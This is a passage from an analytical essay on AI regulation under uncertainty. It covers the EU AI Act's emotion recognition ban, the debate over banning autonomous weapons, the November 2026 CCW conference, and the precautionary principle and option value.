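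The reasons are in Recital 44, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs. It expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology and lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" among its shortcomings. These shortcomings correspond to three of the standards that Barrett and her colleagues applied in their review, which the Commission's guidelines cite. The recital also gives non-scientific reasons: the technology is intrusive, it may discriminate, and employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor.

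The scope of the ban depends more on these other reasons than on the science. According to the guidelines, a call centre may use voice recognition to track its customers' anger but not its employees'. The software and the quality of the evidence are the same in both cases, but a customer can hang up, whereas an employee could lose a job. A supermarket may likewise use cameras to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, provided it does not track its staff.

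The exceptions are narrow under the guidelines. An employer may not monitor stress in general or use the technology to detect burnout, but may measure stress in someone who operates dangerous machinery. Employees with autism may use it to help them understand their colleagues. Detecting tiredness in pilots needs no exception, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. A safety exception would make little sense if lawmakers had believed the technology could never work, since nobody should rely on a useless instrument near dangerous machinery.

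Article 5 also prohibits AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The guidelines give the example of a police force that rates people as likely terrorists from their age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban does not cover software that forecasts where crimes will happen, or tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on verifiable facts.

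The stated reason for this ban is the moral principle that people should be judged on what they have done, not on what a machine predicts from their characteristics. The guidelines even list benefits of crime prediction, such as helping police forces with few resources. A perfectly accurate tool would still be unlawful if it relied on profiling alone, so supporters of the ban don't need to claim that such tools never work.

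Both prohibitions still allow research. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Developers can therefore keep looking for evidence that would justify changing the law.

In 2026, the European Commission considered whether to extend the emotion recognition ban. Its consultation drew many suggestions for a broader ban, and several respondents wanted it to cover sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found no immediate need to extend the ban, citing a lack of evidence that the existing rules would fail to protect people. Outside work and education, the Act treats emotion recognition as "high-risk", so providers must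 meet safety requirements. But those requirements had not yet taken effect, so nobody could have gathered evidence about how well they worked.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. The amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports. They cover sexual images made without consent and images of child sexual abuse. The ban on emotion recognition did not change. The amendment also postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. These systems include emotion recognition aimed at customers or migrants, so the safeguards that the Commission preferred to a wider ban will not apply until then.

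### Why ban something that does not work?

Prohibiting a product that cannot do its job may still be useful, because companies sell such products and governments buy them. Sharma cites the Israeli company Faception, which says it can tell from a photograph whether someone is a terrorist and describes its method as "objective like blood testing". In 2018 the EU itself began using a system at its borders, iBorderCtrl, that looked for signs of lying in travellers' faces. Outsiders had trouble finding out how well it worked. In 2023 the EU's highest court refused access to documents about the project to protect commercial interests, according to Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?*.

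Even visible failure does not always stop a project. Raji and colleagues mention a facial recognition trial by New York's transport authority that went ahead despite a reported error rate of 100 per cent. When the target is a feeling or a personality trait, failure is not visible. A mistranslated contract soon causes complaints, but an applicant whom a machine has rejected as "insufficiently enthusiastic" cannot prove the judgment wrong, and the employer never sees how well that person would have done. The employer may be satisfied with any tool that shortens the list of applicants cheaply.

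The second premise of the argument for a ban, that people would deploy the technology despite its failings, is therefore much better supported here than for autonomous weapons. The harm is also easy to document. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and one of the accused had to file for bankruptcy. MIDAS did not read faces, but it shows how people are harmed when officials act on the output of a system that does not work.

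Existing law could deal with part of the problem. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about products, and Raji and colleagues think that selling an impossible product could qualify. Sharma points out that the agency would have to show that the claim was misleading, which brings back the difficulty of proving impossibility, and that it has no authority over police departments. A rule against false advertising would also not stop a buyer from knowingly using an unreliable tool.

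Opponents of emotion recognition sometimes undermine their own case by exaggerating what it can do. Sharma gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use it to accurately pick out dissidents in public places. That fear assumes that the technology works. Sharma argues that it might lead to a ban at protests while encouraging employers to trust the same software in job interviews. Campaigners can avoid the contradiction by arguing that the software will misjudge people if it fails and will expose feelings they are entitled to keep private if it works. This argument does not require the claim that the software can never work, but it does require a moral premise about privacy.

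### Three remedies for the same weakness

Sharma describes American organisations that agree the science is weak but have proposed very different measures. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group, wrote that emotion recognition stood on "markedly shaky foundations". It recommended prohibiting the technology's use in high-stakes decisions, but not research or development. In 2021 a Brookings Institution report also found little scientific basis for the technology and proposed banning its use in federal law enforcement. The report opposed a complete ban because the technology might make valuable contributions that "warrant further research". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, wants to ban the technology outright.

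AI Now's proposal has the least demanding factual premise, that nobody has shown the technology to be reliable enough for decisions about someone's job or liberty. The evidence on facial expressions supports that premise. The case for the proposal would still hold if accuracy improved modestly, because a tool that is right about 60 per cent of the people it flags is still unfit to decide whom to arrest. The proposal's weakness is that somebody has to define "high-stakes", and sellers will argue that their product only advises the person who decides.

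The Brookings ban has a clearer boundary but covers much less. It would not reach private employers or most American police, who work for cities, counties or states. The EU, by contrast, prohibits emotion recognition by employers and schools but allows the police to use it on the public under the high-risk rules. Both approaches rest on similar doubts about the science, so the difference must come from judgments about whose power is most dangerous and what lawmakers would accept.

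The research on faces is not enough to justify an outright ban. Either the technology must be incapable of ever working, which the 2024 study of reaction videos makes doubtful, or it must be wrong to use even if it works. The Center for AI and Digital Policy cites both pseudoscience and human rights, but the case for a ban has to rest mainly on human rights. Supporters of a complete ban would also have to explain why a blind person should not have software that describes how a face looks to others.

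A regulator could also put the burden of proof on the seller. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, whom Sharma quotes, propose this for systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future. They say society should consider such systems "presumptively illegitimate" until developers justify them. For emotion recognition, a regulator could require a company to show that its software matches what employees privately report feeling, in the cultures and workplaces where it will be sold, before anyone may use it on them. If the critics are right that no system can do this, the rule would keep every product off the market, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that the task is impossible.

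## Separating competence from morality: autonomous weapons

The European ban on emotion recognition rests partly on weak science, which better software could fix, and partly on employers' power over their staff, which would remain even with better software. Objections to autonomous weapons divide in a similar way. An objection is contingent if it would not apply to a sufficiently capable machine, and intrinsic if it would hold however well the machine performed. One way to sort them is to ask which would still apply to a weapon that judged every target as well as the best human commanders.

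| Objection | Effect of such a weapon on the objection |
|---|---|
| Machines cannot tell civilians from combatants | Answers it |
| Machines cannot judge proportionality | Answers it |
| A machine should not decide to kill | None |
| Nobody would answer for unlawful killings | Weakens it, because there would be fewer of them |
| Wars would become easier to start | Strengthens it |
| Rival states would race to build the weapons | Strengthens it |

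Fears that autonomous weapons will make war easier and lead to arms races are neither contingent nor intrinsic, because they grow as the weapons improve. An advocate of a ban can hold these fears and also doubt that the weapons can distinguish civilians from combatants, since a weapon may win battles and still kill the wrong people. But better engineering will weaken the argument about civilians while strengthening the one about war and arms races.

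### Reading intentions

Human Rights Watch expects that machines will fail to distinguish civilians from combatants because they cannot read intentions. Its 2012 report gives the example of two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier would recognise that the mother is afraid and the children are playing, but an autonomous weapon might detect only a person running towards it and two people with guns.

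In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, answers that the laws of war seldom require anyone to work out what another person is thinking. An enemy soldier in uniform is a lawful target even when asleep, so an attacker only has to recognise the uniform. Surrender has outward signs, such as raised hands or a white flag. The law protects a soldier who gives such a sign, but not one who merely wishes to stop fighting. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and many of the acts that count, such as shooting or carrying ammunition to the front line, are visible.

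Heller argues that fighters would have stopped faking surrender long ago if soldiers could usually see through it. That is a fair point about soldiers, but it does not show that machines would detect fake surrenders as well as soldiers do, and he admits that there is no obvious way to compare soldiers and machines on this.

In the toy gun example, Heller expects a machine to do at least as well as a soldier if the guns look like toys or the mother shouts something clear. If the guns look real and her words are unclear, he concedes that a human would be better at seeing that the children are playing. He then imagines a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die. He thinks this recruit, coming across two fifteen-year-olds in the middle of a battle, is very likely to make a serious mistake.

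Heller's legal argument narrows Human Rights Watch's claim considerably, though how far depends on the war. Most decisions may require no judgment of intention when the enemy is a uniformed army, but the cases where he concedes that such judgment is needed could be common when guerrillas dress as farmers.

It also matters which human the machine has to match. Heller compares machines with real soldiers, and says that most critics accept human soldiers as the standard. But a paper he cites for this, by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, refers to a "competent and conscientious human soldier", a description that doesn't fit his terrified recruit. The "reasonable military commander" is also an ideal. A machine could make fewer mistakes than exhausted recruits and still fall short of the law. Heller's comparison is therefore less relevant to whether machines can meet the legal standard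 than to whether they would do more harm than the troops they replaced. Advocates of a ban need to answer his comparison on that second question.

### Weighing civilian lives against military gain

Human Rights Watch's argument about proportionality is stronger, and its opponents grant much of it. Human Rights Watch quotes two critics of the ban who describe proportionality as partly "an ethical issue of attaching weights to the variables at stake". It also quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, as saying that such judgments must above all be a matter of "common sense and good faith".

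Heller thinks programmers could build into autonomous weapons the methods that armies already use to estimate civilian harm. He thinks military advantage is harder to estimate, and comparing the two is harder still. For example, a commander may have to weigh the loss of vital civilian infrastructure against the destruction of one tank with four soldiers inside. Heller expects machines to have difficulty with such comparisons because there is no common unit for measuring both.

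He sees no reason to think that people do better. Anderson and Waxman, writing with the lawyer Daniel Reisner, reported that many military lawyers doubt whether soldiers can apply the test either. People who fire from a distance have a further problem, because a cruise missile may take 15 minutes to arrive and civilians can walk into the area in the meantime. If experienced officers disagree about most attacks, a machine's disagreement with them is weak evidence that it is unfit for the job, but that doesn't show that the machine is fit.

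Heller also relies on the precision of autonomous weapons. He cites the short film *Slaughterbots*, in which a tiny drone kills a man with three grams of explosive. As long as armies aim such drones at military targets, he writes, the expected harm to civilians will be zero. But this assumes that the drone has identified its target correctly. Accurate aim reduces harm to bystanders, but it doesn't protect a civilian whom the software has mistaken for a general.

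Most of these difficulties disappear where few civilians are present, as in the undersea combat that Anderson and Waxman considered.

### What researchers have measured

Heller's evidence about machines comes largely from commercial products. A system from the Chinese company Malong Technologies sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people do. PatScan, a security product, recognises some types of weapon, such as semi-automatic assault rifles, with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Neither figure comes from a battlefield, where there is smoke and people try to deceive the attacker.

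Even 95 per cent accuracy may be far too low. Suppose 1,000 people cross a square and 20 of them carry rifles. A detector that correctly classifies 95 per cent of armed people and 95 per cent of unarmed people will flag 19 of the 20, but also 49 of the other 980. A weapon that fired at everyone it flagged would attack 68 people, 49 of them unarmed.

The evidence about people comes from laboratory experiments. Joshua Correll and colleagues briefly showed participants images of Black and white men holding either guns or harmless objects such as wallets, and asked them to decide quickly whether to shoot. Participants shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They could tell guns from other objects equally well whatever the man's race, but needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. In a similar experiment by Kevin Fleming and colleagues, American military cadets mistook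 tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

These experiments give good reason to doubt that soldiers judge strangers accurately under pressure. But the participants were looking at pictures and were not under fire, so the experiments do not show how often soldiers attack the wrong person in war.

Heller infers that machines would be free of such biases because they feel no fear or fatigue, but that does not follow for a system that learns from human decisions. One trained on soldiers' past choices of targets could learn their stereotypes. A software error also recurs in every copy of the weapon, unlike one recruit's panic.

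Nobody appears to have given soldiers and an autonomous weapon the same realistic test and published the results. Combat has not provided the missing data either. Heller cites reports of autonomous weapons in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and names a Russian and a Ukrainian drone that can attack without human intervention. But he notes that it is unclear whether either has ever done so, because operators normally supervise them. Nobody can calculate the weapons' error rate without knowing which attacks they made on their own.

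In the summary of his article, Heller says it is "only a matter of time" until autonomous weapons obey the laws of war better than soldiers. This is as categorical as the claims he criticises. In his conclusion, he calls this outcome "highly likely" in one place but elsewhere says only that it is hard to exclude, which is all the evidence supports.

### A warning from supporters of a ban

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists who want a ban, warned other advocates not to rely on the argument that these weapons can't distinguish civilians from combatants. They pointed out that if people condemn the weapons as indiscriminate, the weapons become acceptable once they can make that distinction.

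Rosert and Sauer trace the argument to earlier campaigns. Advocates won treaties against anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 by arguing that these weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, some of whom had worked on the earlier campaigns, used the same argument. But engineers can keep improving a targeting system's ability to make this distinction, which a landmine will never be able to make.

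Rosert and Sauer agree that current and foreseeable machines cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. They call a technical solution unlikely but not impossible, and think that this possibility keeps drawing advocates into pointless hypothetical debates. They also fear that a campaign centred on civilians will lead only to restrictions, such as confining the weapons to the high seas. Their moral objection is that the argument from distinction implies that machines may freely kill combatants as long as civilians are not harmed.

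They want advocates to put human dignity first because it is both the stronger moral argument and the more durable one in a campaign. Campaigners benefit from an argument that no discovery about machines can refute, but its durability is not evidence that it is correct.

### Dignity

Rosert and Sauer argue that a weapon that selects its own victims reduces them to data points, because it has no conception of what it means to take a life. In their view, this wrongs combatants as much as civilians. Christof Heyns made a similar objection as UN special rapporteur, and held that no level of technical competence could justify using these weapons.

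Heller replies first that the weapon carries out targeting rules that people have given it, so the people who chose the rules, not the weapon, have decided to kill. He also argues that the objection would condemn much of modern warfare. Artillery crews fire at enemies they never see, and American drone operators have killed groups of unidentified men because the men's behaviour resembled that of terrorists. A victim of a missile cannot tell whether a person or a machine launched it, and some victims might even prefer a machine because it does not kill out of racial hatred.

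A defender of the dignity argument can either accept that consequence and condemn those practices too, or find a relevant difference between them and autonomous weapons. The best candidate is that an artillery officer chooses a particular hill at a particular time, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a description and leaves the machine to find whoever fits it. Even the drone operator judges that these particular men fit the description. The disagreement is over whether that judgment is morally important enough to support a ban, and testing a weapon will not resolve it.

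Rosert and Sauer add that how a society kills matters to the society itself. They argue that if no soldier carries the psychological burden of a death, the public may lose touch with humanitarian norms. This is partly a prediction, and researchers could look for evidence of it in countries that already fight mainly with drones.

If machines ever become better than soldiers at sparing civilians, following the dignity argument would mean accepting more civilian deaths. Duncan Purves and two other philosophers, who doubt that a machine can act for the right reasons, concede that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh that concern. Other opponents would still reject the weapons. Heller calls their position an article of faith because no fact could disprove it. That is too dismissive, since people can test a moral principle by asking what else it commits them to, as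 Heller himself does with artillery.

Human Rights Watch tries to give these moral objections legal force through the Martens Clause, which protects people under the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. As evidence of public conscience, Human Rights Watch cites a 2013 survey in which 68 per cent of Americans with a view on the weapons opposed them. In an international survey of 1,002 people in 2015, 56 per cent were opposed. Critics answer that existing law leaves few gaps for the clause to fill. Rosert and Sauer prefer not to rely on the clause because it draws the moral argument back into a legal dispute.

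### Accountability

Suppose an autonomous weapon fires on a bus full of civilians, in an attack that the commander did not order and the programmer did not foresee. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, which the weapon lacks. Human Rights Watch concludes that usually nobody could be convicted. It adds that the victims' families would rarely win damages either, because governments and their contractors are often immune from such lawsuits.

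Heller replies that the same gap exists when a soldier honestly mistakes a bus for an army truck. The soldier has committed no war crime, so no commander is guilty of failing to prevent one. Prosecutors could charge someone who deliberately programmed a weapon to attack civilians. They could also charge a commander who knew and did nothing, even without identifying the programmer, because the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it is enough to show that the culprit belonged to a group under the commander's control.

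This reply deals well with deliberate crimes. It is less convincing about unlawful killings as a whole, because courts can punish soldiers who kill out of rage or hatred. If a machine made the same attack because of a fault, nobody could be punished unless someone had behaved criminally in building or using it. Whether more killings would go unpunished overall depends on how often machines and soldiers attack unlawfully, which nobody knows.

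The objection also depends on current law, which a legislature could change, for instance by making it a crime to activate a weapon without adequate testing. Human Rights Watch considers another remedy, a fund that would pay victims without proof of fault, but doubts that many governments would set one up. It also argues that compensation does not assign blame.

### Easier wars and arms races

A government that sends robots into battle loses fewer soldiers and may therefore face less opposition to a war. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and thinks it is understated. In experiments with the public in two Western countries, Robert Johns and Graeme Davies found that support for military action also fell as foreign civilian deaths rose. A weapon that reduced both soldier and civilian deaths would therefore weaken two restraints on war.

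Heller nevertheless doubts that this argument justifies a ban. A ban would expose soldiers to danger to discourage their leaders from going to war, and soldiers defending their own country, such as Ukraine's, would bear that risk too. Anderson and Waxman compare this to holding endangered people hostage. The argument would also count against any weapon that protects its user, including sniper rifles.

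The experiments measured public opinion in democracies, not decisions to go to war, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Dictators worry less about voters, but they depend on soldiers' obedience. Human Rights Watch warns that even hardened troops may refuse to fire on their own people, whereas an autonomous weapon would not refuse. That danger does not depend on whether the weapon can recognise civilians, because the ruler would want it to attack them.

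According to the arms race argument, two states might both be safer without autonomous weapons, yet each builds them because it expects the other to and fears falling behind. The United States spent $18 billion on research into unmanned systems between 2016 and 2020, according to Heller. Human Rights Watch adds that machines reacting to one another at great speed could escalate a conflict out of control.

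Anderson and Waxman's main reply is that a treaty would not stop an arms race among the states most likely to build the weapons if those states ignored it. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because designers expect many weapons to switch between remote control and autonomous operation. An inspector could examine a drone and still not know how its owner would use it in a war. An arms race would still be dangerous, but a ban would help only if the main rivals joined and could check on one another.

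### From a total ban to narrower rules

Human Rights Watch was still asking for an absolute ban in 2016, but the campaign later centred on human control. By 2023, Heller reports, the Stop Killer Robots coalition wanted a treaty against systems that "do not allow for meaningful human control".

The demand for meaningful human control does not depend on a forecast about machines, since a government can require human control over a weapon however capable the weapon is. But nobody has settled what "meaningful" requires. An officer who approves a machine's suggestion every few seconds takes part in each decision but may control very little. Seventy states, including the United States and Britain, acknowledged in a 2022 joint statement on autonomous weapons that they disagreed about this. Heller opposes the requirement altogether. If soldiers are as unreliable as he believes, giving one of them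 the final decision could add errors.

The Red Cross proposed a more detailed scheme in 2021. Sauer told Defense One (2021) that the announcement was "potentially game-changing", because the Red Cross's position had greatly influenced earlier bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. The advocacy group Article 36 welcomed the scheme, including its combination of prohibitions and regulation, in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*.

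In a March 2026 paper, the ICRC called for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target people directly. For all others, it would limit the targets, area and duration of operation. Armies could use them only where no civilians were present, and people would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

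This scheme handles the uncertainty about competence better than a categorical claim does. Engineers can escape the ban on unpredictable weapons by building one whose behaviour people can predict. The ban on targeting people would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. Armies could still use autonomous weapons against tanks or missiles in empty areas, which would preserve some of the benefits that Anderson and Waxman wanted.

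The scheme fits the dignity argument less well. A tank usually has a crew, and a machine that destroys the tank kills them without anyone having decided on that attack. Someone who believes that such a killing violates the dignity of a soldier on foot needs to explain why it is acceptable when the soldier is inside a vehicle. The distinction may still be a sensible compromise because machines can recognise a tank more easily than a guerrilla, but that reason concerns competence rather than dignity.

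### The review conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. A group of government experts had until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. By August of that year, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the group's text.

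In October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed negotiations on a draft protocol, to be finished by 2028. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted one a year earlier.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol, but the proposed wording grew weaker through the week. Løvold's account of the closed meetings relies partly on unnamed sources. According to that account, a text under discussion at about two o'clock on the last night still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate",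 and the other phrase was gone.

The expert group now has a mandate to develop an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay prohibitions on weapons that target people.

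During the conference, the campaigners announced a new count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. A government open to negotiating has not promised to accept a ban, so the figure shows that many states are willing to make a treaty, but not that they agree on its contents.

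The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons. A state can hold either position without believing that machines will one day judge targets well. Turkey's delegate similarly told the expert group that the work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, according to a UN transcript.

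Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the convention, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions after talks there failed. Rosert and Sauer thought in 2019 that this was likely to happen again. Such a treaty could include a development ban without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country.

The drafts written under the convention seem to deal mainly with use. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a November 2024 version that contained several prohibitions on use, including one on using the weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked the expert group to add a prohibition "to develop and use" weapons triggered by presence, proximity or contact, the words the 1997 landmine treaty uses for mines set off by people. This request suggests that the draft did not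 already prohibit developing them.

The Red Cross also wanted to restore a rule from earlier drafts that limited the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. Without that rule, a weapon might attack a school because soldiers had once occupied it, even if they had since left.

The experts' final text probably contains no general ban on development, but this is not certain, because the request is only indirect evidence about development and the experts revised their report again in September. The November mandate does not require the group to include such a ban, or any other prohibition, in the instrument it will draft.

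## Deciding whether to act now or wait for evidence

Nobody has shown whether machines will ever be able to judge targets lawfully. Governments need a policy in the meantime, because doing nothing also has consequences. They can choose one without answering that question if they decide how much evidence of danger they need before acting.

The usual argument for acting early is the precautionary principle. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, a state that faces a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

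This wording requires little, since a state may still delay for other reasons, such as expense. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) distinguishes a weak form of the precautionary principle, in which uncertainty is no reason to refrain from precautions, from a strong form, in which uncertainty is itself a reason to take them. Under the strong form, anyone who cannot rule out serious harm must take serious measures to prevent it.

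Human Rights Watch applied the Rio wording to weapons in 2016, in reply to critics who called a ban premature. It argued that autonomous weapons meet the principle's three conditions. The threat is serious and irreversible, because the weapons would be hard to eliminate once armies had them. The science is uncertain, because nobody can prove that engineers will or will not solve the problem. A treaty would be a cost-effective measure, because it would cost little to negotiate and implement compared with the harm it might prevent.

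The precautionary argument does not depend on the claim that machines can never judge targets lawfully. Precaution is a response to uncertainty, and someone who knew that claim to be true would not be uncertain. Campaigners who rely on precaution therefore need only say that nobody has shown the weapons to be safe.

The weakest part of the principle is its estimate of a ban's downsides, which includes diplomacy and administration but not the civilians whom a better weapon might have spared. Anderson and Waxman insist that supporters of a ban must accept responsibility for that possible loss. There may turn out to be no such loss, but it is potentially the largest downside of a ban, and an estimate that omits it can't establish that the downsides are small.

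### Sunstein's objection

The American law professor Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including inaction. A government that follows it must ban autonomous weapons because they might kill civilians. But the government must also not ban them, because machines might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, in which case a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. A compromise carries some of each risk, so the principle forbids that as well.

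Sunstein thinks regulators should be able to act before harm is proven. He accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, much as people buy insurance against unlikely accidents, but he objects to looking at only some of the risks. He thinks the precautionary principle seems useful because people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, fear dangers that come easily to mind, and overlook the side effects of regulation. For example, a swarm of killer drones is easier to picture than a family that survived because a machine did not fire. This may explain why some people support a ban, but it does not show that they are wrong.

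In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Noah Sachs replies that the strong form shifts the burden of proof, so that companies have to research the dangers of their products before anyone is harmed. It does not require anyone to eliminate all risk or ignore tradeoffs. Shifting the burden is workable for a pesticide because the maker can run trials and present the results.

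But if Sachs is right, the strong form is a poor argument for a development ban, because a government cannot reasonably require developers to prove that a weapon is safe while outlawing the research that might prove it. Shifting the burden of proof fits a use ban better, since developers could keep testing the weapon, but no one could use it until they had proved it safe.

### Gardiner's and Steel's repairs

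In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes the critics' case as a dilemma. They argue that the principle's weak form is trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that its strong form is incoherent, for the reason Sunstein gives.

One proposed solution is to consider only the danger that matters in the context. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection need not count the risk of breeding resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this because there is no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious side effect. The same objection applies to anyone who counts the civilians that machines would kill but not those that soldiers kill now.

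Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). It relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but applies it only under four conditions. Steel gives them as follows:

1. Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the possible outcomes.
2. The precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe.
3. The precaution costs very little.
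4. Any alternative might end in catastrophe.

A treaty banning autonomous weapons does not clearly meet these conditions. It would not be certain to prevent a catastrophe while Russia and the United States stayed outside it, and the size of its downsides is one of the main points in dispute. Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy, because almost any sensible rule recommends a precaution that is sure to work and has little downside. Gardiner's principle therefore gives little help with hard cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that various precautionary practices in navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

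Steel's solution is to make the precaution proportionate to the threat, which he defines as being consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions.

Suppose a campaigner's rule is "ban anything that might cause irreversible harm". Under this rule, a ban on autonomous weapons fails the consistency test, because the ban itself might lead to deaths. A ban could pass under a more demanding rule, such as "restrict an activity if there is scientific evidence that it will cause irreversible harm", if there is good evidence that machines misidentify people but only speculation about the lives a future machine would save. The campaigner would then have to show that a use ban or a moratorium, which would probably have smaller drawbacks, could not prevent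 the same harm.

This improves on the strong form because it makes the two sides compare evidence. It also makes the result depend on how much evidence the chosen version requires, which Steel leaves to be decided case by case.

### When nobody knows the probability

Many defenders of the precautionary principle apply it only to threats that reach some minimum level of plausibility. Without this requirement, any imagined catastrophe would justify a ban. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that the requirement has several names, including the "anti-paranoia requirement".

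But a threshold is useful only if people can tell whether it has been met. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) makes this point about proposals to protect AI systems that have a significant chance of being able to suffer. Experts disagree about what would count as a sign of consciousness and whether such signs would be evidence of it in a machine, so every estimate of that chance has a large margin of error. If the threshold lies inside that margin, nobody can apply the rule with confidence.

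Forecasting whether machines will ever judge proportionality has a similar but milder problem, because engineers can at least test performance. Past predictions about AI do not give a reliable probability either. If a government set its threshold at 10 per cent and its advisers gave estimates from 2 to 40 per cent, it could not tell whether the threshold had been met.

Some decision rules, such as maximin and minimax regret, need no probabilities. Minimax regret compares each option with the best the decision maker could have achieved in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which recommend the same choice only in special cases. Replacing a disputed probability with a rule may therefore just start a dispute about which rule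 to use.

### Collingridge's dilemma and option value

Waiting usually brings more evidence, but it has a drawback that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but few people foresaw smog and traffic jams. By 1970 both were obvious, but many homes, shops and jobs were in places that people could reach only by car.

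The International AI Safety Report, an assessment for policymakers, describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly. A government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm, but one that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work. Laws, like technologies, can become hard to change. An agency that enforces a ban has staff and a budget to protect, and companies that have adapted to the ban may want to keep it.

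The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 how irreversibility affects such decisions, using the development of natural areas as their example. Suppose a planner can dam a valley, which is equally likely to bring a net gain of 60 or a net loss of 40. Building now has an expected value of 10. Suppose also that a year's study would reveal which result to expect, but the delay would reduce the gain to 55. A planner who waits will build only if the study predicts a gain, so waiting has an expected value of half of 55, or 27.5. Waiting is better by 17.5 because it keeps the choice open. This benefit is called option value, and it exists even for a planner who doesn't dislike risk.

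Option value often favors caution, since an army that has bought a weapon may never give it up. But a permanent ban on development also removes an option, because research teams disperse and nobody finds out what the technology could have done. A ban on use that allows testing keeps open the choice to adopt the technology or reject it, as long as nobody breaks the ban. A moratorium on development preserves that choice less well, because less evidence arrives while it lasts.

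### How fast to adopt a risky technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) built an economic model of this problem. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors won't be able to switch back. For example, schools might not be able to give up language models even after learning that the models harm students' education.

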